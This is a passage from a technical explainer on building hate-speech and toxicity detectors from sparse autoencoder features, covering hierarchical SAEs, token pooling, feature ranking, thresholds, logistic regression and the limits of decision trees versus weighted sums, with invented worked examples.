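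One resulting tree starts from a feature for science, technology and research. That feature has a child feature for scientific disciplines, which in turn has one child for words such as "science" and "scientists" and another for names such as "biology" and "physics". Luo and colleagues report that parents and children in their trees are active together more consistently than pairs matched after training separate SAEs, and that reconstruction is no worse.

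This design should help with the insult problem if the general insult feature is in a small SAE and the slur features are in a larger one, because the small SAE has to reconstruct the activations for slurs without the larger one's features. But each of the four is otherwise an ordinary SAE, so absorption can still happen if an insult feature and a slur feature are in the same one.

Cao and colleagues instead put the tree inside a single dictionary. A child can be active only if its parent is, so its strength is set to zero whenever the parent's strength is zero. Training rebuilds the activation from the top layer of the tree, then from the top two layers, and so on, and adds up the errors:

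loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − (x̂₁ + x̂₂)‖² + … + ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂_L)‖²

Here x̂₁ is the contribution of the features in the top layer, x̂₂ is the contribution of those in the next layer, and L is the number of layers. Another term reduces the number of features that are never active.

The team argues that a link between two features can be meaningless even if the parent is active whenever the child is. In one of their SAEs, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a feature for political parties look like its child. They therefore also require the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept. To test a pair, they train a linear probe to detect when the child is active, then check whether both parent and child are among the five features whose directions are closest to the probe's.

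On GPT-2 Small, more pairs passed this test in Tree SAEs than in ordinary, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs. Matching-pursuit SAEs, described in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), choose features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. They gave the best reconstruction but had more splitting and absorption than ordinary SAEs. Children of the same parent in a Tree SAE were active together less than 3% of the time, so they covered different cases. The test somewhat favors Tree SAEs, since their training encourages the two properties it measures. Tree SAEs also had more features that were never active, and some of their pairs failed the test.

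The parent requirement can make a detector miss hateful content. If the insult feature is inactive on a slur, its child, the slur feature, must be inactive too, whereas in an ordinary dictionary with absorption the slur feature still detects the slur. Cao and colleagues' training penalizes these misses because every layer has to help rebuild the activation, but anyone using a Tree SAE as a detector should still check it on texts where the parent feature activates only weakly.

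### Are the learned hierarchies meaningful?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six designs on images, including ordinary SAEs, two kinds of Matryoshka SAE and a design with a fixed hierarchy. It did not test the designs of Luo and Cao. Each dictionary had about 6,100 features. For every design except the one with a fixed hierarchy, the team counted feature A as the parent of feature B if A was active for at least 90% of B's activity, weighted by strength.

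The table gives average results for four of the designs on activations from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One Matryoshka SAE is trained to rebuild activations with dictionaries of different sizes, and the other with different numbers of active features.

| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Features below the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
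| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity limits | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Fixed hierarchy | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

Many features in an ordinary SAE already fit into a sensible hierarchy, but nearly all of them are on just two levels. Forcing features into a hierarchy can make them harder to interpret. The design with 361 parents and 16 children for each had a nominally complete hierarchy, but many of the children had no clear meaning. One parent responded to living rooms and kitchens, but its children had no obvious connection to either.

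The Matryoshka SAE with nested activity limits had the deepest hierarchy. It put chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, but it put angels under birds too. A feature for pools had child features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for all of them. Grouping features by word could put a slur together with a harmless word with the same spelling. The hierarchy was also partly repetitive, with about 1,700 features active on largely the same images as a sibling.

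Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Every design had many groups with this pattern. This affects any readout that uses a threshold. If the insult feature has a strength of 3 on a mild slur and 0.5 on a severe one, a detector with a threshold of 1 catches only the mild one. The study probably undercounts complete absorption, because the 90% rule leaves out most pairs in which the parent is often inactive.

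### Comparison with human hierarchies

The study checked its measures on ImageNet, a large image collection whose categories people arranged in a hierarchy. In 94% of ImageNet's links, the child category was more specific than its parent by the measure the study used for SAE features. This supports the measure, but it doesn't show that the hierarchies SAEs learn match ImageNet's. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* does compare SAE features with ImageNet's categories and reports hierarchical structure in a vision model.

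There is good evidence that language model activations contain hierarchies that people use, whether or not an SAE recovers them. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and level, they estimated a linear map from the activation of an item, such as Tokyo, to the activation of its parent, Japan. They used the map to find a direction for each parent, then tested the directions on held-out parts of the hierarchy. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

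On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the closest direction was the correct parent 75% of the time. Shuffling the parents reduced accuracy to below 2% on all four models tested. Changing the activation along these directions made Llama 3.1 8B favor the new parent over the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions, so the model seems to use this information, at least in part. Mistakes included placing dolphins under fish.

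These results suggest that the hierarchies in SAEs are shallow at least partly because of limitations in the SAEs themselves. However, Sakata and colleagues tested only items whose parent categories the model could already name, in domains where people largely agree on the categories. People agree less about how to categorize attacks. For example, Meta's and HateCheck's definitions differ on whether "Immigrants are stupid" is hateful, so a learned hierarchy of attacks could match one definition and not the other.

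### "Is a kind of" is different from "together with" and "unless"

Even a perfect hierarchy would cover only part of hateful content. A link from parent to child means that the child is a kind of the parent, as a slur is a kind of insult and an insult is a kind of attack. These links are useful for finding all the features for the part of hateful content that is an attack. If the general insult feature misses slurs, a detector can still catch them by adding the strengths of the insult feature's children.

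The definition of hateful content also requires an attack to occur together with a protected group. An attack is not a kind of protected group, and most texts about Danes contain no attack, so neither can be the other's parent. A feature for insults to Danes could be a child of both in the hierarchies in Grandien and colleagues' study, which allow several parents per feature, but Luo's and Cao's designs allow only one.

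Zhang, Lin and Lee go further and use a concept lattice, which matches groups of features to groups of concepts. In their framework, several features can define a concept by all being active at once, which is what "together with" requires. They tested the framework only on synthetic data.

Rules with "unless" are harder to capture in a hierarchy. A slur quoted in a history lesson is still a slur, so a good hierarchy keeps the slur feature active and might add a more specific feature for quoted slurs. The link between the two features doesn't show that the more specific one should change the label from hateful to harmless. The readout has to make that change, through a negative weight or a condition. The trees in this section only organize the dictionary and are not decision trees.

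### Concepts that form a curve

Some concepts vary continuously, and neither a list nor a hierarchy represents this well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, ages, colors and days along curved shapes, or manifolds, where nearby points have similar meanings. When they gradually moved activations from the center for "Wednesday" to the center for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

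An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. A small group of features can be active along the whole curve, and their strengths together give the position, or each feature can cover only one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two and often use more features than they need. Features that seem to represent separate kinds of a concept may therefore cover different parts of a continuous range.

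The severity of an attack could be such a range. Bhalla and colleagues didn't test it, but the Berkeley scale measures hate by degree. Separate features might cover contempt, dehumanization and calls for violence. Raising the threshold on the contempt feature would not then select more severe posts, because that feature weakens once a post moves on to dehumanization. A hierarchy could place all three under "attack", but it would not record that dehumanization lies between the other two.

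To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues look for features that are active together more or less often than their connections to other features would explain. This method recovered the known shapes in synthetic data. They consider it less reliable for real SAEs, where one feature may cover part of a curve and also respond to something else.

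## Building a flat representation: one feature or a weighted sum

If separate features cover contempt, dehumanization and calls for violence, whoever builds a detector has to pick the most useful one or add several together. Both options are flat, and they share a procedure:

1. Collect texts with labels, such as hateful and harmless.
2. Compute a sparse code for every token.
3. Pool the codes, so that each text has one strength per feature.
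4. Rank the features by how much stronger they are on hateful texts than on harmless ones.
5. Keep the first feature, or the first few.
6. Give each feature a weight.
7. Choose a threshold for the score.

Helff and colleagues change the order when words have their own labels, as in their test on colors, by ranking features on individual tokens first and pooling the scores at the end. They also keep only the strongest features on each token, 50 in the color test and 32 in their tests on harmful content.

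### Pooling over tokens

Suppose the slur feature has a strength of 4 on one token of a post and 0 on the others. Its mean is 0.5 if the post has 8 tokens and 0.02 if it has 200, so the mean can miss a slur in a long post. The maximum is 4 in both cases. But the maximum depends only on the strongest token, so a post with one spurious activation can score as high as a post with a slur in every sentence, and a long post has more tokens on which a spurious activation can occur.

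Both methods also discard information about where each feature was active. A post that calls dentists stupid and later praises Danes can have the same pooled strengths for "insult" and "Danes" as a post that insults Danes.

Applying the weights before pooling instead of after doesn't change the score if pooling takes the mean, but it can if pooling takes the maximum. Suppose a slur feature has strength 4 on one token, a threat feature has strength 4 on another, and each feature has a weight of 0.5. Pooling first gives a score of 4. Weighting first gives each of the two tokens a score of 2, so the maximum is 2.

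Helff and colleagues use the mean by default, while *Qwen-Scope* uses the maximum. The maximum has done better in direct comparisons, though on other tasks. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting false statements in a model's answers, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Another option is to use only the last token, whose activation can draw on the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that this worked best for environmental topics, while the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. When Bricken, Marcus and colleagues classified prompts about biology as harmful or harmless in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, the maximum did better on synthetic prompts and the last token did better on a human dataset. They suspect that the maximum overfits, because it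 gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

Pooling can also be learned. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention pooling, in which training determines how much each token counts toward an average. That average can still dilute a short harmful passage in a long text, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) replaces it with a maximum over tokens. The paper also tests a compromise that averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest average.

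### Ranking the features

Helff and colleagues rank each feature j by the difference between two averages:

dⱼ = E[fⱼ | y = 1] − E[fⱼ | y = 0]

Here fⱼ is the feature's strength, y is 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless, and E is the average over the examples with that label. A single-feature representation uses the feature with the highest d. A multi-feature representation uses the top k, which helps when splitting or absorption has spread a concept over several features.

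*Qwen-Scope* ranks features by how often they are active instead of how strong they are. The two rankings can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Feature | On hateful texts | On harmless texts | Difference in mean strength | Difference in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slur | strength 10 on 10% | never active | 1.0 | 10 points |
| Insult | strength 2 on 60% | strength 2 on 20% | 0.8 | 40 points |

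The mean difference ranks the rare slur feature first. But a detector that flags any text on which that feature is active has a balanced accuracy of (10% + 100%) / 2 = 55%, while the same kind of detector using the insult feature gets (60% + 80%) / 2 = 70%. Ranking by difference in frequency always picks the better feature for this kind of detector, because the detector's balanced accuracy is 50% plus half that difference.

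For each language, the Qwen team ranked features on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and tested them on 1,000 others. On English texts, using more than a very small number of features helped little.

Both rankings score each feature separately, so the top five could all respond to slurs and miss other kinds of attack. They also leave out features that indicate a text is harmless. A feature for teaching is probably more common in harmless texts, which would put it near the bottom of the list, even though it distinguishes the history lesson from the sentence about the bus.

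People can also choose the features by hand. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through an SAE, collected the features that were strongest or most often active, and discarded irrelevant ones after reading their descriptions. Three to eight features remained per layer for each method. This is quick but unlikely to find the features needed for "No Danes allowed in here", which contains no offensive word.

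### What positive weights can and cannot do

The score of a multi-feature representation is a weighted sum:

a = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

In *ActivationReasoning*, the weights add up to 1 and can decrease with a feature's rank. None of them is negative. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for slurs, 0.3 for demeaning stereotypes and 0.2 for mentions of a protected group:

| Text | Slur | Stereotype | Group | Score |
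|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong slur | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Three moderate cues | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The threshold has to be 1.5 or lower to catch the second text, and any such threshold also catches the first. The sum therefore doesn't require the cues to occur together. At a threshold of 1.5, the slur feature is enough by itself at a strength of 3, the stereotype feature at 5 and the group feature at 7.5. If the group feature gets that strong, the detector will flag a text that merely talks about Danes.

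Limiting the strengths changes this. If every feature counts as 1 when active and 0 when not, all three cues together score 1.0 and any two score at most 0.8, so a threshold of 1 requires all three. The disadvantage is that a barely active feature counts as much as a very strong one. The detector would also miss the bus sentence unless the stereotype and group features were active on it.

### Choosing the threshold

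Helff and colleagues choose the threshold τ that gives the highest balanced accuracy on the labeled examples:

τ = the value that maximizes ½ (TPR(τ) + TNR(τ))

TPR is the share of positives that score at least τ, and TNR is the share of negatives that score below τ. Suppose four hateful texts score 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and five harmless texts score 2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The harmless text that scores 2.0 could be the history lesson.

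| Threshold | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 2.0 | 25% | 80% | 52.5% |

A threshold of 0.9 gives the best balanced accuracy, but it may be a bad choice for moderation because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how rare hateful posts are. If 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, a detector with this threshold catches about 38 of them and wrongly flags 190 harmless posts. A moderator who can't review that many would need a higher threshold.

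The threshold also has to match the pooling. *ActivationReasoning* defines it for token scores, but uses the same τ for whole texts:

evidence for the concept = max(mean of a over the tokens − τ, 0)

If one token in a 20-token post scores 2.0 and the others score 0, the post's mean score is 0.1. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the token but not the post. Anyone who pools scores should therefore choose the threshold using pooled scores.

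The number of features can matter more than the exact threshold. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Helff and colleagues found almost no difference between automatic thresholds and one set by hand. But accuracy on the simplest puzzles ranged from 38% to 94% depending on how many features represented each concept, and from 66% to 94% depending on how many features the system kept per token. The paper's descriptions of the best configuration seem to swap these two settings, so it is unclear which number belongs to which setting. Accuracy also depends on how the system turns detected concepts into answers, so not all of the variation comes from detection.

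### Logistic regression and negative weights

Logistic regression is also flat, but it learns its weights and an offset b from the labels, and the weights can be negative:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ + b))

In the earlier example, the slur and teaching features had strengths of 4 and 0 in the bus sentence, and 4 and 3 in the history lesson. With weights of 1 and −1 and an offset of −2, the sums are 2 and −1, which give probabilities of 88% and 27%. A sum with only positive weights can't give the lesson a lower score than the bus sentence, because neither feature is weaker in the lesson.

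The same negative weight lowers the score of a hateful post that happens to mention a lesson.

A negative weight can also reflect an accident in the training data. In Bricken and colleagues' experiment, a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as word counts and italics, got a large negative weight because it appeared mostly in harmless synthetic prompts. Removing the feature and retraining reduced performance on some of the synthetic datasets but not on the human dataset. A quotation feature could get a negative weight in the same way if the harmless examples in a hate speech dataset contain more quotation marks. A person can see what an SAE feature responds to and suspect such an accident, which is much harder with a linear probe's weights on raw activation values.

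Logistic regression can use the whole dictionary instead of a few selected features. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, added up each feature's strengths over all tokens and set the result to 1 if the total was above 1, and to 0 otherwise. On toxic texts in five languages, they report these F1 scores:

- all SAE features: 0.85 to 0.90
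- a linear probe on raw activations: 0.80 to 0.85
- only the features with the largest mean differences: 0.75 to 0.80

The comparison with the probe isn't entirely fair, since the probe used only the last token while the features came from the whole text. The ranking of the small selections and the full dictionary depends on the test. Across a wider set of tests, which included training on one language and testing on another, the small selections had a higher average F1 than the full dictionary, and their scores varied less. A classifier trained on the full dictionary has tens of thousands of weights to learn, so it may pick up details of one language that don't carry over to others.

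### Colors named directly and colors implied

Weighted sums should be most useful when a text implies a concept without naming it, because several features may then be weakly active. Helff and colleagues tested this with Rail2Country, their dataset of descriptions of trains whose cars are painted in the colors of a national flag. One version names every color, and the other replaces some names with similes, such as "painted like a tomato". The table shows how often two methods detected the colors in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

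| Method | Llama, named | Llama, similes | Gemma, named | Gemma, similes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE readout | 95% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Weighted sum of several features | 100% | 93% | 100% | 91% |

The improvement on similes is large, but the sum may not account for all of it. Helff and colleagues searched for candidate features in the training set and selected the final ones on a validation set, and the dataset includes a validation set with similes. The results cover only ten similes, so the selection may have favored features that respond to those particular objects. In these descriptions a tomato always stands for red, so a tomato feature would be enough to detect the color, though it would presumably also be active on a recipe that mentions tomatoes.

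Detection seems to depend on the object in the simile. In Gemma, the sum detected yellow every time for "like a lemon" and "like a sunflower", but only 12% of the time for "like a banana". All five similes for red had perfect scores in both models.

A single feature may be enough to represent a named color. In a separate test on layers near the original one, Helff and colleagues used one feature per color with automatic thresholds. The system named the right country about 93% to 94% of the time, the same as Gemma with several features per color.

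### Training one feature to be enough

Instead of searching a finished dictionary, researchers can train an SAE so that one chosen feature represents the concept. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, did this for toxicity with Llama 3 8B. They added a term to the usual loss:

loss = reconstruction error − [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where p = 1 / (1 + e^−h)

Here h is the chosen feature's value before the SAE makes the code sparse, and y is the text's toxicity label. On a token from a fully toxic text (y = 1), the added term is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1, so training pushes h up on toxic texts and down on clean ones. Since h is a weighted sum of the SAE's input values, the added term alone would train an ordinary linear probe, so SCAR in effect trains a probe as one of the SAE's features.

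Every token gets the label of its text, so "bus" is labeled toxic in the bus sentence. Härle and colleagues expect this to average out because words like "bus" also appear in clean texts.

The chosen feature became steadily stronger as toxicity increased, including on ToxicChat, a dataset not used for training. Across all the datasets, which also covered safety and Shakespearean style, a decision tree needed up to 98% fewer nodes to reach an F1 of 0.9 with SCAR than with an SAE without the added term.

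However, the toxicity labels came from Perspective, the tool that flagged nearly every sentence denying a threat in HateCheck. Training on these labels could build the same mistakes into the feature. The test on ToxicChat wouldn't reveal these mistakes, because its graded toxicity scores also came from Perspective.

In a follow-up, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, extended the method to several concepts at once and called the result a guided SAE. They also introduced a score for how completely one feature captures a concept:

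FMS = a₀ × [2(a₀ − a₁) + g] / 2

Here a₀ is the accuracy of the best single feature, a₁ is the accuracy of the best feature that remains after removing it, and g is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more features. A perfect feature has a₀ = 1, a₁ = 0.5 (chance) and g = 1, for a score of 1.

| Concept | Accuracy of best feature, ordinary SAE | Same, guided SAE | FMS, ordinary SAE | FMS, guided SAE |
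|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Private information (average of 24 types) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Toxicity improved least. Removing the toxicity feature from the guided SAE lowered the best accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.71, so other features carried much of the same information. In the paper's examples, the second-best feature was active only on derogatory terms, yet it could detect most toxic texts.

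The ordinary SAE in the table may also be a weak baseline. A publicly available SAE, trained without labels on far more text, had a single feature that classified toxicity with an accuracy of 0.79, slightly higher than the guided SAE. Fine-tuning that SAE with toxicity labels raised the accuracy to 0.83 but made reconstruction slightly worse. So labels help, but a good SAE seems to provide much of the benefit without them.

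In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2026) also build the classification task into the SAE, but they do this by attaching a classifier, so no single feature has to represent the whole concept.

Härle and colleagues suspect that toxicity is too complex for one feature and suggest splitting it into narrower concepts, such as hate speech and profanity. A guided SAE could in principle have separate features for protected groups, attacks and the speaker's stance, but each would need its own labels. PLEAD's marked slots are such labels, though very few are for stance.

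## Building a decision tree, and what it can express that a sum cannot

A detector with separate features for protected groups, attacks and stance still needs a way to combine them. In a decision tree, the result of one test determines which feature the next test uses, so a feature can decide the output in one branch and have no effect in another.

### How a tree grows

A decision tree starts with all the labeled texts in one group. The algorithm in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a version of CART, splits this group in two by comparing one feature's strength with a threshold. It tries every feature and, for each one, a threshold between each pair of neighboring strengths in the data.

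A good split produces groups that consist mostly of one class. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of its texts are hateful:

Gini impurity = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The impurity is 0 if all the texts belong to one class and 0.5 if the two classes are equally common. For each candidate split, the algorithm averages the impurity of the two new groups, weighting each by its number of texts. It chooses the split with the lowest average. The Gini gain is the original impurity minus this average.

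Suppose a slur feature has strengths of 0, 2, 5 and 6 on four hateful texts, and 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four harmless ones. There are five possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Above it: hateful / harmless | Below it: hateful / harmless | Gini gain | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 0.033 | 62.5% |
| 1.5 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 2.5 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 0.033 | 62.5% |
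| 4 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0.167 | 75% |
| 5.5 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 4 | 0.071 | 62.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the same for thresholds of 1.5 and 4. Gini gain is higher for 4 because every text above that threshold is hateful. Later splits can still sort out the mixed group below it.

The algorithm then repeats the search within each new group. It stops splitting a group when all its texts belong to one class, when it has too few texts, or when the tree reaches a depth limit, the largest number of tests allowed on any one text. The final groups are called leaves. A new text passes through the tests to one leaf, and its probability of being hateful is the share of hateful training texts in that leaf. Helff and colleagues use this probability as the concept's score.

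Most SAE features are inactive on most texts, so the best threshold is often just above zero. Bricken and colleagues built a small tree to detect prompts about biological weapons. All its thresholds were close to zero, so each test in effect checked whether a feature was active at all.

### Slurs, quotations and demeaning claims

Here is an invented example with 100 hateful and 100 harmless texts. It has three features, each active or inactive on a text: S for slurs, Q for quotations and D for demeaning claims.

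- S is active on 80 hateful and 40 harmless texts.
- Among the texts with S, Q is active on 4 hateful and 34 harmless ones.
- Among the texts without S, D is active on 15 hateful and 6 harmless ones.

A detector that uses S alone catches 80% of the hateful texts and passes 60% of the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is 70%.

The full set of 200 texts has an impurity of 0.5. Splitting on S divides it into groups of 120 and 80 texts. Two thirds of the texts in the first group are hateful, so its impurity is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.444. One quarter of the texts in the second group are hateful, so its impurity is 0.375.

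average impurity = (120/200) × 0.444 + (80/200) × 0.375 = 0.417

Gini gain = 0.5 − 0.417 = 0.083

Splitting the texts with S on Q, and the rest on D, gives four leaves:

| Leaf | Hateful | Harmless | Probability of hate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, no Q | 76 | 6 | 93% | hateful |
| S and Q | 4 | 34 | 11% | harmless |
| no S, D | 15 | 6 | 71% | hateful |
| no S, no D | 5 | 54 | 8% | harmless |

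The rule is "if S, then not Q; otherwise D". It flags 91 hateful texts and 12 harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of (91% + 88%) / 2 = 89.5%.

The split on Q lowers the average impurity over all 200 texts by 0.175, more than twice as much as the split on S. The split on D lowers it by 0.061. Pruning can later remove splits that contribute too little. It looks for the version of the tree that minimizes this quantity:

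average impurity of the leaves + α × number of leaves

The split on D adds one leaf, so pruning removes it if α is above 0.061.

This tree's leaf probabilities give only four possible scores, so a moderator can't adjust the threshold gradually. Raising it above 71% removes the whole leaf of demeaning claims, which lowers false alarms from 12 to 6 but also the number of hateful texts caught from 91 to 76. A weighted sum of raw strengths allows much finer adjustments.

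The probabilities are also correct only if half of all texts are hateful. If only 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, the first leaf receives about 38 hateful and 57 harmless posts, so the probability there is 40%, not 93%. The scikit-learn documentation recommends balancing the classes before training, because trees are otherwise biased toward the more common class. Anyone who does this has to correct the probabilities afterward.

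The tree also doesn't check where in the text Q is active. If someone adds a quoted song title to "Get off our bus, you X", the tree classifies the post as harmless.

### What a weighted sum can already express

Helff and colleagues use trees because a concept may require slurs and stereotypes to occur together, or may exclude educational uses of the same words. They write that such patterns "cannot be captured by linear aggregation alone".

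That is true of the weighted sums in their paper, which have no negative weights and no limit on the strength of a feature. It isn't true of weighted sums in general. If each feature counts as 1 when active and 0 when inactive, sums can express all of these rules:

| Rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| S and D | S + D ≥ 1.5 |
| S but not Q | S − Q ≥ 0.5 |
| (S or D) but not Q | S + D − 2Q ≥ 0.5 |

The last rule has the same form as the paper's sketch of hate, with educational uses in place of quotations. Logistic regression could therefore learn that sketch from features that are either on or off.

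If the inputs are raw strengths and the features can be arbitrarily strong, a weighted sum can't express even "S and D". The sum has to stay below the threshold for every text with only S, however strong S is, so the weight of S can't be positive. The same is true of D. A text with both features therefore can't score higher than a text with neither.

A tree may beat a weighted sum just because its thresholds turn feature strengths into yes or no, and not because it uses any relation between features. Researchers can test this by giving the sum on-off features too, as Gallifant and colleagues did with their classifiers.

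### Rules that no weighted sum can express

The tree for slurs and quotations is beyond any weighted sum, even with on-off features. Suppose the weights s, q and d and the threshold τ gave the same labels as the tree:

1. The tree flags a text with only S and a text with only D and Q, so s ≥ τ and d + q ≥ τ, which add up to s + d + q ≥ 2τ.
2. It passes a text with no active features and a text with all three, so 0 < τ and s + d + q < τ, which add up to s + d + q < 2τ.
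3. Both can't be true, so no such weights exist.

The same kind of argument ruled out a weighted sum for the policy that bans both insults to protected groups and praise for hateful figures.

The tree is close to a simple sum, though. The rule S + D − Q ≥ 0.5 gives the same label as the tree for six of the eight combinations of the three features. The two differ only when D and Q are both active. In that case, the tree flags the text only if there is no slur, while the sum flags it only if there is one.

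The invented counts don't specify how often D and Q are active together. If they never are, the sum also has a balanced accuracy of 89.5%. Suppose instead that D is active on half the texts with a quoted slur (2 hateful and 17 harmless), and that Q is never active without S. The sum then catches 93 hateful texts but flags 29 harmless ones, and its balanced accuracy falls to 82%. Changing the rule to S + D − 2Q ≥ 0.5 restores it to 89.5%, so a fair comparison with the tree has to use the best weighted sum rather than the first one considered.

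There are four ways to label the two disputed kinds of text, assuming the other six combinations keep their labels:

| Quoted demeaning claim, no slur | Quoted demeaning claim with a slur | Weighted sum that does this |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | S + D − 2Q ≥ 0.5 |
| harmless | hateful | S + D − Q ≥ 0.5 |
| hateful | hateful | S + 2D − Q ≥ 0.5 |
| hateful | harmless | none |

The tree, in the last row, is the least plausible of the four. It labels a quoted demeaning claim hateful, but harmless if the quotation also contains a slur, because it never tests Q on texts without a slur. This pattern is probably a mistake, and it is the only thing the tree expresses that a sum can't.

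A more sensible rule can also be impossible for a sum. Take "(slur and aimed at a person) or (protected group and call for violence)":

1. The rule flags a text with only the first two parts and a text with only the last two. Each pair of weights reaches τ, so all four weights add up to at least 2τ.
2. It passes a text with only a slur and a protected group, such as a history lesson, and a text with only a call for violence aimed at a person, such as a threat against a dentist. Each of these pairs is below τ, so the same four weights add up to less than 2τ.
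3. Both can't be true, so no weighted sum can implement the rule.

All four labels make sense. The threat against the dentist may break other rules, but it isn't hate speech if it has nothing to do with a protected group.

A tree can implement this rule with four levels and seven leaves. It has to test for a protected group and a call for violence in two places, once for texts without a slur and once for texts whose slur isn't aimed at anyone. This repetition makes the tree harder to read and splits the training examples for those tests between two branches.

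If the dictionary has a single feature A for slurs aimed at a person, a sum can express the rule without a tree. The rule becomes 2A + G + V ≥ 2, where G stands for a protected group and V for a call for violence.

### Many weak cues

A sum works better than a tree when a concept depends on many cues of similar importance. Suppose a text counts as hateful if most of nine cues are present, such as sarcasm, contempt and a sweeping generalization. A sum gives each cue a weight of 1 and flags texts that score at least 5. A tree can't label a text until it has found five cues that are present or five that are absent, and it needs a separate path for every sequence of present and absent cues that leads to that point.

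| Cues | Weights in the sum | Leaves in an exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 9 | 9 | 252 |
| 15 | 15 | 12,870 |

*On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) cites a proof that the size of a single tree for n cues grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n.

A smaller tree can approximate the vote, but it loses information. Suppose each of the nine cues is present in 70% of hateful texts and 30% of harmless ones, independently of the others. The vote over all nine then has a balanced accuracy of 90.1%. A tree of depth 5 tests at most five cues on any text, so it can do no better than a majority vote of five, which has a balanced accuracy of 83.7%. Real cues usually overlap, which would make the difference smaller.

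The items on the Berkeley scale behave somewhat like this, so a sum is a natural way to measure severity. A tree is better suited to exceptions and combinations of particular parts.

A random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, is a compromise. Akutsu and colleagues point out that a forest can represent a majority of n cues with n trees that each test a single cue, which amounts to a sum with equal weights. They also show that slightly fewer trees can represent it without becoming exponentially large. But a person can't read a forest of hundreds of trees as a single rule.

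### Relations that a growing tree can miss

A tree that could represent a concept is only useful if training finds it. Consider the policy on insults and praise again, with 50 texts of each kind:

| | Insult | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | hateful | harmless |
| Hateful figure | harmless | hateful |

Splitting on insult or praise gives two groups with 50 hateful and 50 harmless texts each, so the Gini gain is 0. The same is true of splitting on who the text is about. A two-level tree that tests both features would classify every text correctly, but the algorithm chooses each split by its gain, so it may start with an irrelevant feature that has a small gain by chance.

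This pattern is called XOR. In *Top-down induction of decision trees*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019) note that the best tree for it has only four leaves. But a method that chooses splits by how strongly each feature correlates with the label may need a tree whose size grows exponentially with the number of features before it does better than chance.

They also consider rules in which turning on a feature can never change the label from hateful to harmless. They prove that for some of these rules, all the usual methods of growing trees produce trees far larger than necessary, even if the trees only have to approximate the rule. The size of these trees grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the smallest tree.

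The slur and quotation tree is related to another difficult case on scikit-learn's list, the multiplexer, in which one feature determines which of the others matters. Here S determines whether Q or D matters. The algorithm could split on S first in the invented data because slurs were twice as common in hateful texts as in harmless ones. If they had been equally common, S would have had a gain of 0 too, and the algorithm would have split on another feature first.

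An alternative is to search for the best whole tree at once. This is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. But *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent methods can typically find the best small tree for a real dataset in seconds.

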